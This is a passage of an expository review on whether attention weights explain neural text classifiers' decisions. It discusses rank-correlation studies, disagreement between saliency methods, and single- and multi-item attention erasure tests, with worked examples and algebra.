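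Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that agreement is strong only for the top few words. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, tested this on the two film-review datasets. Their replication over all words gave tau values from 0.17 to 0.32, somewhat lower than the original. They then replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, and compared only as many top words as had non-zero weights, to avoid choosing an arbitrary cut-off. For additive attention, the kind in Jain and Wallace's main results, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.91, measured with a version of tau for top-ranked lists.

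That is a striking change, but it doesn't validate the heatmaps that Jain and Wallace tested. When Neely and Schouten kept the ordinary softmax and compared only top words, the values for additive attention ranged from 0.26 to 0.42. The high averages for sparse attention also have standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.53, and since tau cannot exceed 1, some reviews must fall far below the average. With scaled dot-product attention, another common way of scoring the items, agreement on the top words was moderate for IMDB and close to zero for one class of the shorter SST sentences.

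In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) made attention gradually sparser on IMDB and found that its correlation with gradients and leave-one-out fell. They compared complete rankings, which may explain much of the difference from Neely and Schouten. Sparse attention gives many words a weight of zero, so it cannot reproduce the order that a gradient score gives them. Meister and colleagues also found that the influence of the input words remained spread over much of the text when the weights concentrated on a few positions.

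Counting disagreements near the top of the ranking more heavily also reduces the influence of unimportant words. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used such a weighted tau and obtained an average of 0.92 for additive attention with a bidirectional LSTM. But they compared attention with how much information the attended items carry about the output, pooling the items at each attention rank across the test set. A high value therefore means that, over many texts, the top-weighted items tend to be the most informative. It does not show that the heatmap of any particular review is correct, or that the word at a heavily weighted position matters.

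Wiegreffe and Pinter, who dispute most of Jain and Wallace's argument, called the correlation experiments "convincing" and did not challenge them. However, when they trained models with equal attention weights for every word, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. A model that performs almost as well without learned attention weights is a poor test of whether attention explains decisions, so the tau values of 0.05 to 0.14 on that dataset deserve little emphasis. Attention made a larger difference on IMDB and on the diabetes task, where tau was still between 0.30 and 0.47.

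### Rival measures that disagree with each other

Neely, Schouten and colleagues, who also ran the sparse-attention study, rejected the whole method of comparison in *Order in the Court* (2021). They compared attention with five newer measures of word importance, using a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets. The measures were integrated gradients; LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of a text; DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input; and two approximations to Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words.

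On the LSTM, the newer measures had an average tau of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention, so the gap that Jain and Wallace found persists for the kind of model they studied. On DistilBERT, the measures agreed with one another at only 0.11, while attention agreed with them at 0.17. If low agreement discredits attention there, it discredits the other measures at least as much. (These averages leave out pairs of measures with closely related algorithms.)

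Neely and colleagues infer that the comparison assumes a single ideal ranking that every good method should recover, although several different rankings may describe a model equally faithfully. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reviews the dispute and states directly that seeking a high correlation with another method makes sense only if that method is nearly ideal. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), a later version of the study, Neely, Schouten and colleagues show a film-review sentence for which most methods highlight roughly the same words, yet the average tau is 0.01. They recommend that people instead judge whether an explanation fits their intuition for the task, alongside other diagnostic tests. However, judging by intuition measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

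Jukić and colleagues would keep the comparison but prefer Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and equals 0.99 in the "Rashomon" example. It has the opposite weakness, because one very large score can dominate it, as the score for "great" does in that example. It also doesn't remove the disagreement, since the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT was only 0.20 to 0.27 across four datasets.

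Some of the disagreement comes from the model. Jukić and colleagues retrained their classifiers with penalties that keep the encoder's vectors at different positions from becoming too similar. For the LSTM on SST, the average tau between methods rose from 0.50 to 0.67 with one penalty and 0.68 with the other. The models' accuracy generally stayed about the same.

### The case for saliency methods

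Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention to find important words when other methods exist for that purpose. They specify that the user is a developer who needs to know which input words mattered most to a model's prediction, whether or not the answer looks sensible. For that user and goal, they recommend saliency methods, which include gradient scores, leave-one-out and layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, working backwards to the words.

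Saliency methods usually account for the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight belongs to one step in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information between positions. Attention is hardly more convenient either, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by how well it matches gradients when they could use the gradients directly. They cite Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), who found that even in machine translation, where attention first became popular, saliency methods match words with their translations better than attention does.

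This is a good argument against choosing attention by default, but a method designed to measure importance can still measure it badly. Bastings and Filippova endorse no method and admit that some give unreliable results. They add that a list of word scores cannot fully explain a nonlinear model. They also accept that attention may suit other purposes, and cite a study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people complete a task faster.

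The disagreements on DistilBERT make their advice harder to follow, because a developer still has to choose a saliency method. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the scores can depend on an arbitrary choice in how a program computes the same function. For example, the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. A common rule for relevance propagation splits the credit for a multiplication equally between its two factors. If the program computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the whole product zero.

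You and colleagues then used leave-one-out as the reference for BERT, a larger transformer, on SST and IMDB. Relevance propagation agreed more closely with leave-one-out when they treated the attention weights as constants, especially in the middle and later layers. Jain and Wallace similarly held attention fixed. You and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles saturation. When the scores entering the softmax are large but similar, the slope at that point gives little information about how much the weights would change if a word were removed.

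Attention weights can still help predict the effects of removal in large models if they are first calibrated against erasure. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) observed that averaging the weights over all of a language model's attention heads works for some models and fails badly for others. They removed random parts of many training examples, measured how the probability of the model's response changed, and used the results to learn how much to rely on each head. The resulting scores for new texts were about as accurate as those from methods that perform many removals on every text, and took several times less computation.

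## Zeroing the single highest attention weight

Serrano and Smith tested how changing an attention weight affects the output, which comparing attention weights with other importance scores does not show. In each test document, they set the highest attention weight to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing another weight chosen at random.

### The classifiers and the erasure

Their classifiers assign Yahoo Answers questions to topics such as health or sports, or predict the rating that accompanies an IMDB, Amazon or Yelp review. This IMDB collection has ten ratings, unlike the two-class collection that Jain and Wallace used. The accuracies below and most of the results that follow are for the hierarchical model with a recurrent encoder.

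| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test documents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 | 74.6% |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 | 50.3% |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 | 56.9% |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 | 63.0% |

Yang and colleagues designed the hierarchical model, in which the final attention layer averages sentence vectors into a document vector. Serrano and Smith also built flat models, which have a single attention layer over all the words. They gave each kind of model either a recurrent encoder that covers the full sequence, a convolutional encoder that mixes each item only with its near neighbors, or no encoder. They trained these six designs on four datasets, which produced 24 classifiers.

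The experiments erased items only at the final attention layer. In a hierarchical model, this removes a whole sentence vector, so the experiments did not test the word weights inside each sentence, which often appear in the same heatmap.

After running the classifier normally, the experimenter sets one attention weight to zero and divides the others by their sum so that they again add up to 1. The experimenter then recomputes the weighted sum and reruns only the output layer.

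The division keeps the document vector from shrinking. Without it, zeroing the weight would also increase the influence of the constants that the output layer in Yang and colleagues' model adds to each class's score, and that alone could change the decision.

### How far one erasure can move the output

Consider a three-sentence review and two classes, A (positive) and B (negative). Each sentence has an attention weight and a score $s_i$ for class A, and the classifier chooses A if the weighted sum of the scores is above zero. With the invented numbers in the table, the sum is

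$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.86$$

so the classifier chooses A.

| Erased sentence | Weight | Score | Weighted sum afterwards | Probability of A | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.86 | 0.70 | |
| "We went on a Friday." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.025 |
| "It is superb." | 0.3 | 3 | −0.06 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| "The middle drags." | 0.1 | −1 | 1.07 | 0.74 | 0.001 |

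Erasing the Friday sentence rescales the remaining weights from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the sum rises to 2.0. The classifier still chooses A, with more confidence, because the Friday sentence was taking weight away from the praise. Erasing "It is superb", which has half as much weight as the Friday sentence, flips the decision to B. Without rescaling, erasing the Friday sentence would have lowered the sum to 0.80, which looks like a slight loss of support for A instead of a large gain.

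A general rule follows from the algebra (it is not one of Serrano and Smith's findings). Let $s$ be the original weighted sum and $a$ the weight of the erased item $i$. The other items contribute $s - a s_i$, and rescaling divides this by $1 - a$:

$$s' = \frac{s - a s_i}{1-a}, \qquad s' - s = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(s - s_i)$$

For the Friday sentence, $a/(1-a)$ is 1.5 and $s - s_i$ is 0.76, so the sum rises by 1.14. The earlier formula for zeroing a weight gives a shift of the same size, but it uses the difference between the item and the average of the other items instead of the difference between the item and the original sum. The factor $a/(1-a)$ rises from 1.5 at a weight of 0.6 to 9 at a weight of 0.9. The shift doesn't grow in proportion, because an item with a weight of 0.9 largely determines $s$, so $s - s_i$ is smaller.

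If an item's score equals the weighted average, erasing it has no effect at all, even if its weight is 0.9. The rule also gives the exact condition for a flip. When A wins at first, erasing item $i$ hands the decision to B only if

$$a s_i > s$$

The item must contribute more than the whole sum, which means the rest of the text, taken together, favors B. "It is superb" contributes 0.90, just above the sum of 0.86, while the Friday sentence contributes 0.06.

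The same algebra applies to five or ten classes if $s_i$ is the item's score for the predicted class minus its score for one rival class. The decision flips if the predicted class falls behind any rival. Constants in the output layer do not affect the rule, because the weights sum to 1 and each constant can be added to every item's score. Serrano and Smith used a linear output layer, so the rule holds exactly for their erasures.

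Some evidence suggests that attended items often resemble their average. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured the cosine between each vector from an LSTM encoder and the mean of all the vectors in the text. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Its average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets. On two-class IMDB reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. When vectors are similar, their weighted average changes little with the weights, so no single weight has much effect on it.

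This is a plausible reason for weak effects, but it doesn't prove that a particular erasure must have a weak effect. The cosine compares whole vectors, while the output layer responds only to certain directions, so two vectors can be close overall and still differ in their evidence about the class. In addition, Mohankumar and colleagues used LSTM encoders, whereas the recurrent models in the erasure experiments use a related design, the gated recurrent unit.

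### The top item against a random one

For each document with at least two attended items, Serrano and Smith picked the item with the highest weight and a different item at random. They erased each one separately and subtracted the two effects on the output:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JS} = \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\text{top}}) - \mathrm{JS}(p, q_{\text{random}})$$

Here $p$ is the original output, and $q$ is the output after erasure. A positive difference means the top item had the larger effect. They then plotted the difference against the gap between the two attention weights.

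The difference was positive in the vast majority of documents. The negative values, where the random item had the larger effect, were nearly all close to zero and came mostly from documents where the two items had similar weights. In the hierarchical models for Yahoo Answers, however, the random item had the larger effect more often, even when the weights were far apart.

Many of the positive values were also close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4 (for example, 0.5 and 0.1). The values became clearly larger only at wider gaps, where one item holds most of the weight. The gap between two weights is therefore a poor guide to how much more one item matters than the other.

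The divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in probability. In a two-class model, a fall in probability from 0.70 to 0.60 gives a divergence of 0.0055, less than one percent of the maximum. A point "close to zero" that seems to lie on the axis may therefore represent a change that matters to a user of the classifier.

The divergence also doesn't show the direction in which the output changed. In the three-sentence example, erasing the Friday sentence and erasing "It is superb" both give a divergence of 0.025, with the Friday sentence very slightly higher before rounding. The test would therefore rank the Friday sentence, which has the top weight, just above "It is superb", even though the Friday sentence made A less likely and "It is superb" secured the decision.

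Readers usually take a heatmap to show why the classifier chose one class over another, and decision flips are closer to this question. The table gives the percentage of documents in which each erasure flipped the decision of the hierarchical recurrent models. The last column covers only the documents in which exactly one of the two erasures caused a flip.

| Dataset | Only top flips | Only random flips | Both flip | Neither flips | Top flips, total | Top item's share of single flips |
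|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 | 9.2 | 87% |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 | 14.4 | 90% |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 | 10.3 | 74% |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 | 10.4 | 82% |

Serrano and Smith expected that, if attention is a good guide, the first column would be much larger than the second and the second would be close to zero. The results meet the first expectation fairly well but the second less well, particularly on Amazon, where zeroing a random sentence's weight flipped the decision in 2.7 percent of reviews when zeroing the highest weight did not.

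In 86 to 91 percent of documents, zeroing the weight of the highest-weighted sentence doesn't change the classifier's decision. Serrano and Smith call this "somewhat startling" for models that typically weigh ten or fewer sentences, and they suggest that several sentences may each carry enough evidence for the class. The top-weighted sentence therefore usually matters more than a random one, but the decision seldom depends on it.

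A flip from a rating of 8 to 9 counts as much as a flip from 8 to 1. The IMDB model has ten ratings to choose from and an accuracy of about 50 percent, so it probably makes many close calls between neighboring ratings, which may help explain why it has the highest flip rate of the four.

Erasing the top item can also easily have a larger effect than erasing a random one. The shift from an erasure is proportional to the item's weight, as the earlier formula shows. If the top sentence has a weight of 0.5 and the random sentence a weight of 0.1, the random one must differ from the rest five times as much to have an equal effect. The top sentence would so have the larger effect in most comparisons, even if the weights were unrelated to the evidence in the sentences. The experiment cannot separate this arithmetic advantage from any ability of the attention layer to find important evidence.

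In the flat recurrent models, the top word accounted for 94 to 99 percent of the single flips, compared with 74 to 90 percent for the top sentence in the hierarchical models. A random word among hundreds has almost no weight, so erasing it can hardly change the decision, and Serrano and Smith call the result for words unsurprising. Erasing the top word flipped 7.9 to 14.6 percent of decisions, about the same share as erasing the top sentence did.

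Across all 24 classifiers, zeroing the top item's weight flipped between 4.5 and 41.4 percent of decisions. Every rate above 20 percent came from a classifier without an encoder. The lowest rate came from the hierarchical convolutional model on Yahoo Answers. That model also had the lowest share of flips from the top sentence when zeroing either the top sentence's weight or a random sentence's weight, but not both, flipped the decision. The top sentence accounted for 61 percent of those cases.

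### How many decisions a single item could flip

A flip rate of 10 percent is hard to judge without knowing the share of decisions that zeroing some single sentence's weight could flip. If that share is 11 percent, the highest-weighted sentence is decisive in nearly all of those cases, but if the share is 50 percent, it is decisive in only a fifth of them.

Serrano and Smith give a partial answer in their appendix by choosing the item to erase in two other ways. One is to erase the item whose attention weight has the largest gradient, so that a small increase in its weight would most raise the probability of the predicted class. The other is to erase the item with the largest product of gradient and attention weight.

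The product of attention weight and gradient is a sensible choice given the flip condition. In a two-class model with a linear output layer and no constant, the gradient for item $i$ is proportional to $s_i$, so the product ranks the items by $a s_i$, the quantity that must exceed $s$. If any single item can flip the decision, the item with the largest product will. With five or ten classes, that item may not flip the decision even when another would, because the gradient combines the evidence against all the other classes into one number.

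In the hierarchical recurrent models, the sentence with the largest product flipped 10.8 percent of decisions on Yahoo Answers, 18.4 percent on IMDB, 15.0 percent on Amazon and 14.0 percent on Yelp. The sentence with the largest gradient flipped slightly more on Amazon, 15.1 percent. These are minimum figures for how often one sentence can flip the decision. Zeroing the top attention weight therefore flipped the decision in at most 85 percent of the Yahoo Answers documents where one sentence could flip it, and in at most 68 percent of those on Amazon.

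Attention clearly misses some decisive sentences, but far fewer than the 90 percent of unchanged decisions might suggest. The product should find most of the sentences that can flip a decision, yet it still leaves more than 80 percent of decisions unchanged, so most of these documents probably had no single decisive sentence.

Attention does better in the comparison with gradients alone. In 14 of the 24 classifiers, zeroing the weight of the item with the largest gradient flipped fewer decisions than zeroing the largest weight. In the flat recurrent model on IMDB, for example, the gradient choice flipped 11.0 percent of decisions and the attention choice flipped 14.6 percent. A word may be strong evidence for the class but have so little weight that erasing it changes nothing. Choosing the item with the largest product of gradient and weight flipped more decisions than choosing by weight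 alone in all 24 classifiers.

Researchers still use the single-item flip rate to score explanation methods. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, defines it as the percentage of predictions that change when the most important token is removed, and treats a higher percentage as a sign of greater faithfulness. The survey takes a low score as a sign that the top-ranked token was not decisive, but this can happen either because the method chose the wrong token or because no token was decisive. The score is useful for comparing two methods on the same classifier and texts, where the number of decisive tokens is the same for both, but much less useful for comparing classifiers.

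Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, ran a version of the test closer to how people read heatmaps. They deleted the top-ranked word from the input and reran the whole classifier, including the encoder. Across five datasets and five encoders, deleting the word with the highest attention weight flipped an average of 8.4 percent of decisions with additive attention and 5.4 percent with scaled dot-product attention. When they chose the word by the product of attention weight and gradient, these averages rose to 11.7 and 8.2 percent.

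The low rates therefore don't depend on erasing inside the model. They range from 3.0 percent on hospital summaries of about 2,180 words to 16.7 percent on film-review sentences of about 20 words. Text length can't fully explain this range, even though one word is a larger share of a short text, because the rate was only 4.5 percent on tweets of about 22 words. Chrysostomou and Aletras don't report results for erasing a random word in this test, so it shows how often the top word is decisive but not how much more often than a random word.

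The number of possible outputs also affects the flip rate. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) removed the highest attention weight while a model translated German into English, choosing each word from a vocabulary of up to 50,000. They did this by setting the corresponding score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero and rescales the others. This changed 48 percent of function words, such as "the" and "is", and 85 percent of content words, compared with about a tenth of the decisions in the recurrent classifiers.

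Serrano and Smith warn that almost anything might flip a decision when there are so many possible outputs, so a high flip rate in translation could just mean that the output is fragile. Another result from Moradi and colleagues counts against that explanation for content words. When they erased every weight except the highest, a far more drastic change than zeroing one weight, the model still produced 83 percent of the content words.

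## Zeroing attention weights in order until the decision flips

Zeroing a single weight leaves most decisions unchanged, and for those texts it can't show whether the attention ranking is right. Serrano and Smith therefore ran a second test, in which they kept erasing items until the decision flipped. For one text and one ranking of its attended items, the steps are:

1. Run the classifier and note the most probable class.
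2. Set the weight of the highest-ranked remaining item to zero, and rescale the other weights so that they again sum to 1.
3. Recompute the weighted sum and rerun the output layer.
4. If the most probable class is still the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, stop, and divide the number of erased items by the number of items in the text.

If a ranking puts the decisive items first, the decision flips after only a small fraction of the weights are zeroed. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) had already used the same stopping rule when deleting words from the input, and called the result the switching point.

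A fraction of 0.4 doesn't show by itself whether a ranking is good, because the best possible ranking might give 0.05 or 0.39. Serrano and Smith therefore compared several rankings of the same items. If another order flips the decision with fewer erasures than the attention order, even by luck, then the attention ranking failed to put a smaller decisive set first.

When attention and gradients disagreed in the correlation experiment, either could have been wrong, and the experiment had no way to check. Here, running the output layer once verifies that zeroing the smaller set of weights flips the decision. But a ranking may still be poor even if no other ranking in the comparison flips the decision with fewer weights.

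### The four rankings

The attention ranking orders items from largest weight to smallest, and a random ranking is the minimal control. The other two rankings apply the gradient-based choices from the single-item test to the whole list. One orders items by the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the other by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

These gradients differ from the gradient scores for words, because they start at the attention layer and don't pass through the encoder. Let $s_{i,k}$ be the score that item $i$ gives to class $k$, let $p_k$ be the probability of that class, and let $c$ be the predicted class. With a linear output layer,

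$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial \alpha_i} = p_c \sum_k p_k \,(s_{i,c} - s_{i,k})$$

The sum compares the item's score for the predicted class with its score for each rival, weighting more probable rivals more heavily. The gradient therefore measures the evidence in the item, which the heatmap leaves out, and is negative when the item favors the likely rivals. *Reversed Attention* (2024) studies the backward pass through the attention layers of GPT language models and shows that this pass implicitly computes its own attention matrix.

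In the three-sentence review from the single-weight test, there are only two classes and the probability of A is 0.70, so each gradient is the sentence's score for A multiplied by about 0.21 (0.70 × 0.30).

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score for A | Gradient | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We went on a Friday." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "It is superb." | 0.3 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
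| "The middle drags." | 0.1 | −1 | −0.21 | −0.02 |

The attention order erases the Friday sentence first, which raises the weighted sum to 2.00 and leaves the decision at A. It then erases "It is superb", leaving only the complaint, so the sum falls to −1 and the decision flips to B after two erasures. The gradient and product orders both erase "It is superb" first, which lowers the sum from 0.86 to −0.057 and flips the decision after one erasure. Three of the six possible orders never flip the decision while any sentence remains, so a random order can do very badly even on a text this short.

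Erasing in attention order removed two sentences before the decision flipped, although erasing "It is superb" alone is enough to flip it. The recorded fraction shows how far down the ranking the test had to go, not how many of the erased items mattered.

### How attention compared

Serrano and Smith found that the attention order often flipped the decision sooner than a random order, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in many cases the attention order needed far more erasures than either gradient-based order.

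The figures are clearest for the 16 classifiers with an encoder. In 10 of them, the gradient order needed fewer zeroed weights than the attention order to flip the decision on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1, so the attention order can have needed fewer on at most 38 percent of the texts. In the six classifiers where the gradient order needed fewer on half of the texts or less, the two orders must have tied on at least 18 percent.

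A lead of one item adds as much to these counts as a lead of two hundred. Serrano and Smith show the sizes of the leads only in box plots, which show a large gap between attention and the gradient-based orders for many classifiers. The product order usually needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient order. In the classifiers without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient order or better.

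Serrano and Smith also added up the original attention weights of all the items erased before the flip. For most classifiers, this total was often lower by about 0.25 or more under the gradient-based orders than under the attention order. They take this as a sign that the rankings disagree about heavily weighted items as well as about the many items with tiny weights. That would answer the main objection to Kendall's tau, that it depends mostly on unimportant words. However, part of the difference is automatic, because the attention order erases the heaviest items first and no other order can remove more weight with the same number of erasures.

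Chrysostomou and Aletras ran the test by deleting words from the input. The table gives the average percentage of words they had to delete before the decision flipped, across five encoders and two kinds of attention.

| Texts | Average length in words | Attention | Gradient | Weight times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 20 | 45 | 35 | 33 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 22 | 88 | 78 | 77 |
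| News (AG News) | 34 | 59 | 49 | 46 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 185 | 38 | 19 | 17 |
| Hospital summaries, type of anemia | 2,180 | 28 | 13 | 10 |

The three rankings perform in the same order on every dataset, so attention's weakness doesn't depend on erasing inside the model. On IMDB, the attention order required more than twice as many deletions as the product order. Even the best figure in the table, 10 percent of a hospital summary, is about 220 words, too many for an explanation a doctor could take in at a glance.

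### Being right about the first item

The count given earlier comes from the text of the appendix to Serrano and Smith's paper, which reports that the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than attention's in 14 of the 24 classifiers. But the appendix's tables show fewer flips in 10 classifiers and more in 14, so the text appears to swap the two numbers.

The difference affects their explanation of the results, because they infer from the count of 14 that the gradient order must gain most of its lead on texts where both orders need several erasures. But in 11 of the 16 classifiers with an encoder, the gradient's top item flipped more decisions than attention's, so the gradient order was already ahead after one erasure.

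Their explanation does fit the other five. In the flat recurrent model on IMDB, for example, erasing the word with the highest attention weight flipped more decisions than erasing the word with the largest gradient, but erasing words in gradient order flipped the decision sooner on far more texts. Erasing one word with a large gradient and a tiny attention weight changes little, but erasing many such words can remove most of the support for the predicted class.

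A ranking can be the best possible for the first removal but worse than others for later ones. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that leave-one-out is optimal at choosing a single word to flip the decision, since it tries every word. However, on IMDB with an LSTM and additive attention, Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete 18 percent of the words in leave-one-out order to flip the decision, but only 7 percent in integrated-gradients order, probably because leave-one-out scores are out of date after the first deletion.

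### Finding the smallest set exactly

Serrano and Smith don't claim that either gradient-based order is optimal, and they rule out a search for the smallest flipping set as too expensive. For their classifiers, though, finding that set doesn't require trying every subset, because the output layer is linear. (This follows from the algebra and is not in their paper.)

Take one rival class $k$, and let $m_{i,k}$ be item $i$'s score for the predicted class minus its score for $k$, with the output layer's constants included. After the items in a set $D$ are gone, the rival is ahead exactly when

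$$\sum_{i \notin D} \alpha_i \, m_{i,k} < 0$$

Rescaling divides this sum by a positive number, which can't change its sign. Each item therefore contributes a fixed amount, $\alpha_i m_{i,k}$, like a word in a linear classifier, and erasing the largest contributions first makes the sum negative with the fewest erasures. Repeating this for every rival class and keeping the smallest set gives the smallest set of items whose erasure flips the decision. With ten classes, this means sorting the items nine times. The hardness result for deleting words doesn't apply, because erasing at the final attention layer leaves the other items' vectors unchanged.

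This helps explain why the product order does so well. With two classes and no constants, it matches the order by $\alpha_i m_{i,k}$, so it always finds the smallest set, not just the best single item. With more classes, it should still come close when one rival class has most of the remaining probability.

Knowing the exact minimum number of erasures would make the test much more informative. If attention needed 12 erasures, that would be strong evidence against its ranking if the minimum were 2, but not if it were 11. Nguyen had such a benchmark for logistic regression, a linear classifier for which leave-one-out gives the best order. On film reviews, the best order flipped the decision after erasing 4.5 percent of the words on average. LIME with 5,000 samples came close to that, at 4.7 percent, while a random order needed 66 percent.

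Zhou and Shah go further. Since people can search for the ranking that does best on a test, they ask why anyone should use a ranking other than the one that flips the decision fastest, if a fast flip is what makes a ranking good. For scores that can't be written as a sum over steps, they suggest searching with simulated annealing, which tries random changes to an order and gradually becomes stricter about which it accepts. Their question challenges the use of both attention and gradients to rank tokens. One reply is that a fast flip is evidence that a ranking is good but doesn't make it good.

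### Why flips come late

Serrano and Smith were surprised by how many items they had to erase under every ranking. For some classifiers and rankings, the median fraction of items erased was 1 or very close to it, so half of the texts kept their class until nearly every item was gone. This surprised them especially in the flat models, which average hundreds of words, and also because each task has at least five classes the decision could flip to. They conclude that in many cases the highly weighted items end up "not actually being the reason for the decision".

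A late flip counts against attention in particular only when another order flips the decision much sooner. In a text of 100 equally weighted words, for example, 90 might each contribute one unit of evidence for class A and 10 might each contribute one unit for class B. The decision stays at A until fewer than 10 of the supporting words remain, so even a perfect ranking needs 81 erasures. No small group of words accounts for this decision, and a ranking that takes 85 erasures is close to the best possible.

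Rescaling helps delay the flip because it makes the remaining weights sum to one again, however few are left. The document vector is then a weighted average of the remaining items, so the classifier keeps its decision as long as that average still favors the same class.

The switching point also depends on the classifier's confidence. For Nguyen's neural network on film reviews, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.81 when words were removed in the order given by leave-one-out or gradients, and higher for LIME. A confident classifier starts further from the boundary between the classes, so more words must be removed before the decision flips. The average fraction of words removed is therefore not a fair way to compare the explanations of two classifiers if one is more confident than the other.

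The result also depends on the task. For the same kind of network, the leave-one-out order required 6 percent of the words on film reviews and 27 percent on newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" can reveal sentiment, while the evidence for a topic tends to be spread over more words. Mohankumar and colleagues, who repeated the test on attended items, similarly expect a late flip when a model decides whether two questions are paraphrases, because that decision depends on the whole sentence. On question answering, by contrast, the ordinary attention ranking flipped the decision quickly, because the model attended to the words of the answer and could not answer without them.

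Serrano and Smith have another objection to late flips, which holds even if the ranking is perfect. If a decision depends on hundreds of words together, no one can keep them all in mind, so listing them doesn't make the decision understandable. This is a good reason to doubt the usefulness of any explanation made of highlighted words, whether the highlights come from attention or gradients.

### Texts that never flip

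If every item on its own favors the predicted class over all the others, so does any weighted average of the items, and no removal order can flip the decision while an item remains. For these texts, Serrano and Smith remove the last item too and give the output layer a vector of zeros. They acknowledge that the zero vector is an arbitrary choice, but some substitute is necessary because an attention layer with no items left has no output.

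The output layer always assigns the zero vector to the same class, because only its constants affect the result. Suppose that class is five stars. If a review's prediction stays at one star until the last erasure, it flips at that step and the review receives a fraction of 1. A review whose prediction stays at five stars throughout never flips, so Serrano and Smith drop it from the analysis. The predicted class therefore determines whether a text that hasn't flipped before the last step is counted. Serrano and Smith don't report how many texts they dropped.

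Dropping these texts is partly justified, because if the decision never flips, there is no point in the ranking to record. Zhou and Shah instead set the fraction to 1 when no number of deletions changes the decision, which keeps the most stable decisions in the average. The choice matters less for comparing two rankings, because a text that neither order can flip is a tie, and dropping it doesn't change the ratio of 1.6 to 1. Dropping it does raise the percentage of texts on which the gradient order was faster, which could push a classifier over 50 percent, so the ratio is more reliable than the percentage.

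A removal test can identify the words that support a decision, but it reveals little when the decision rests on the absence of evidence. If a classifier labels a tweet "no drug reaction" because nothing in it describes one, deleting words is unlikely to produce such a description. This may partly explain why the tweets in Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiment needed so many deletions under every ranking.

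### Evidence against the winning class

A ranking scores well on this test only if it places items that support the predicted class first. Suppose the weights in the three-sentence review were 0.5 for "The middle drags", 0.4 for "It is superb" and 0.1 for the Friday sentence, with the same scores as before. The weighted sum would be 0.71, so the classifier would choose A. A heatmap would highlight the complaint and the praise, the two sentences that matter, and leave the Friday sentence pale.

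This sensible heatmap gives the worst possible erasure order. Erasing the complaint first raises the sum to 2.42. Erasing the praise next leaves only the Friday sentence, whose score of 0.1 still favors A, so the decision doesn't flip while any sentence remains. The gradient order erases the praise first, which lowers the sum to −0.82 and flips the decision immediately. It does better because gradients are signed, unlike attention weights.

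Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict. One could reasonably expect the highest weights to mark the items that push most strongly towards *any* class, and they leave open how to test that. Their definition matches how people usually read a heatmap, as showing why the model chose its class. Under that reading, a highlighted complaint in a positive review misleads the reader, and the test rightly penalizes it. If highlighting only means that a word is influential, part of the gap between attention and gradients is not evidence against attention.

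The test is also deliberately designed to stop at a decision flip, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide how large a change in probability is enough. This works because a classifier with five or ten classes doesn't change its decision easily. For translation or language modeling, Serrano and Smith would want a different threshold for a meaningful change.

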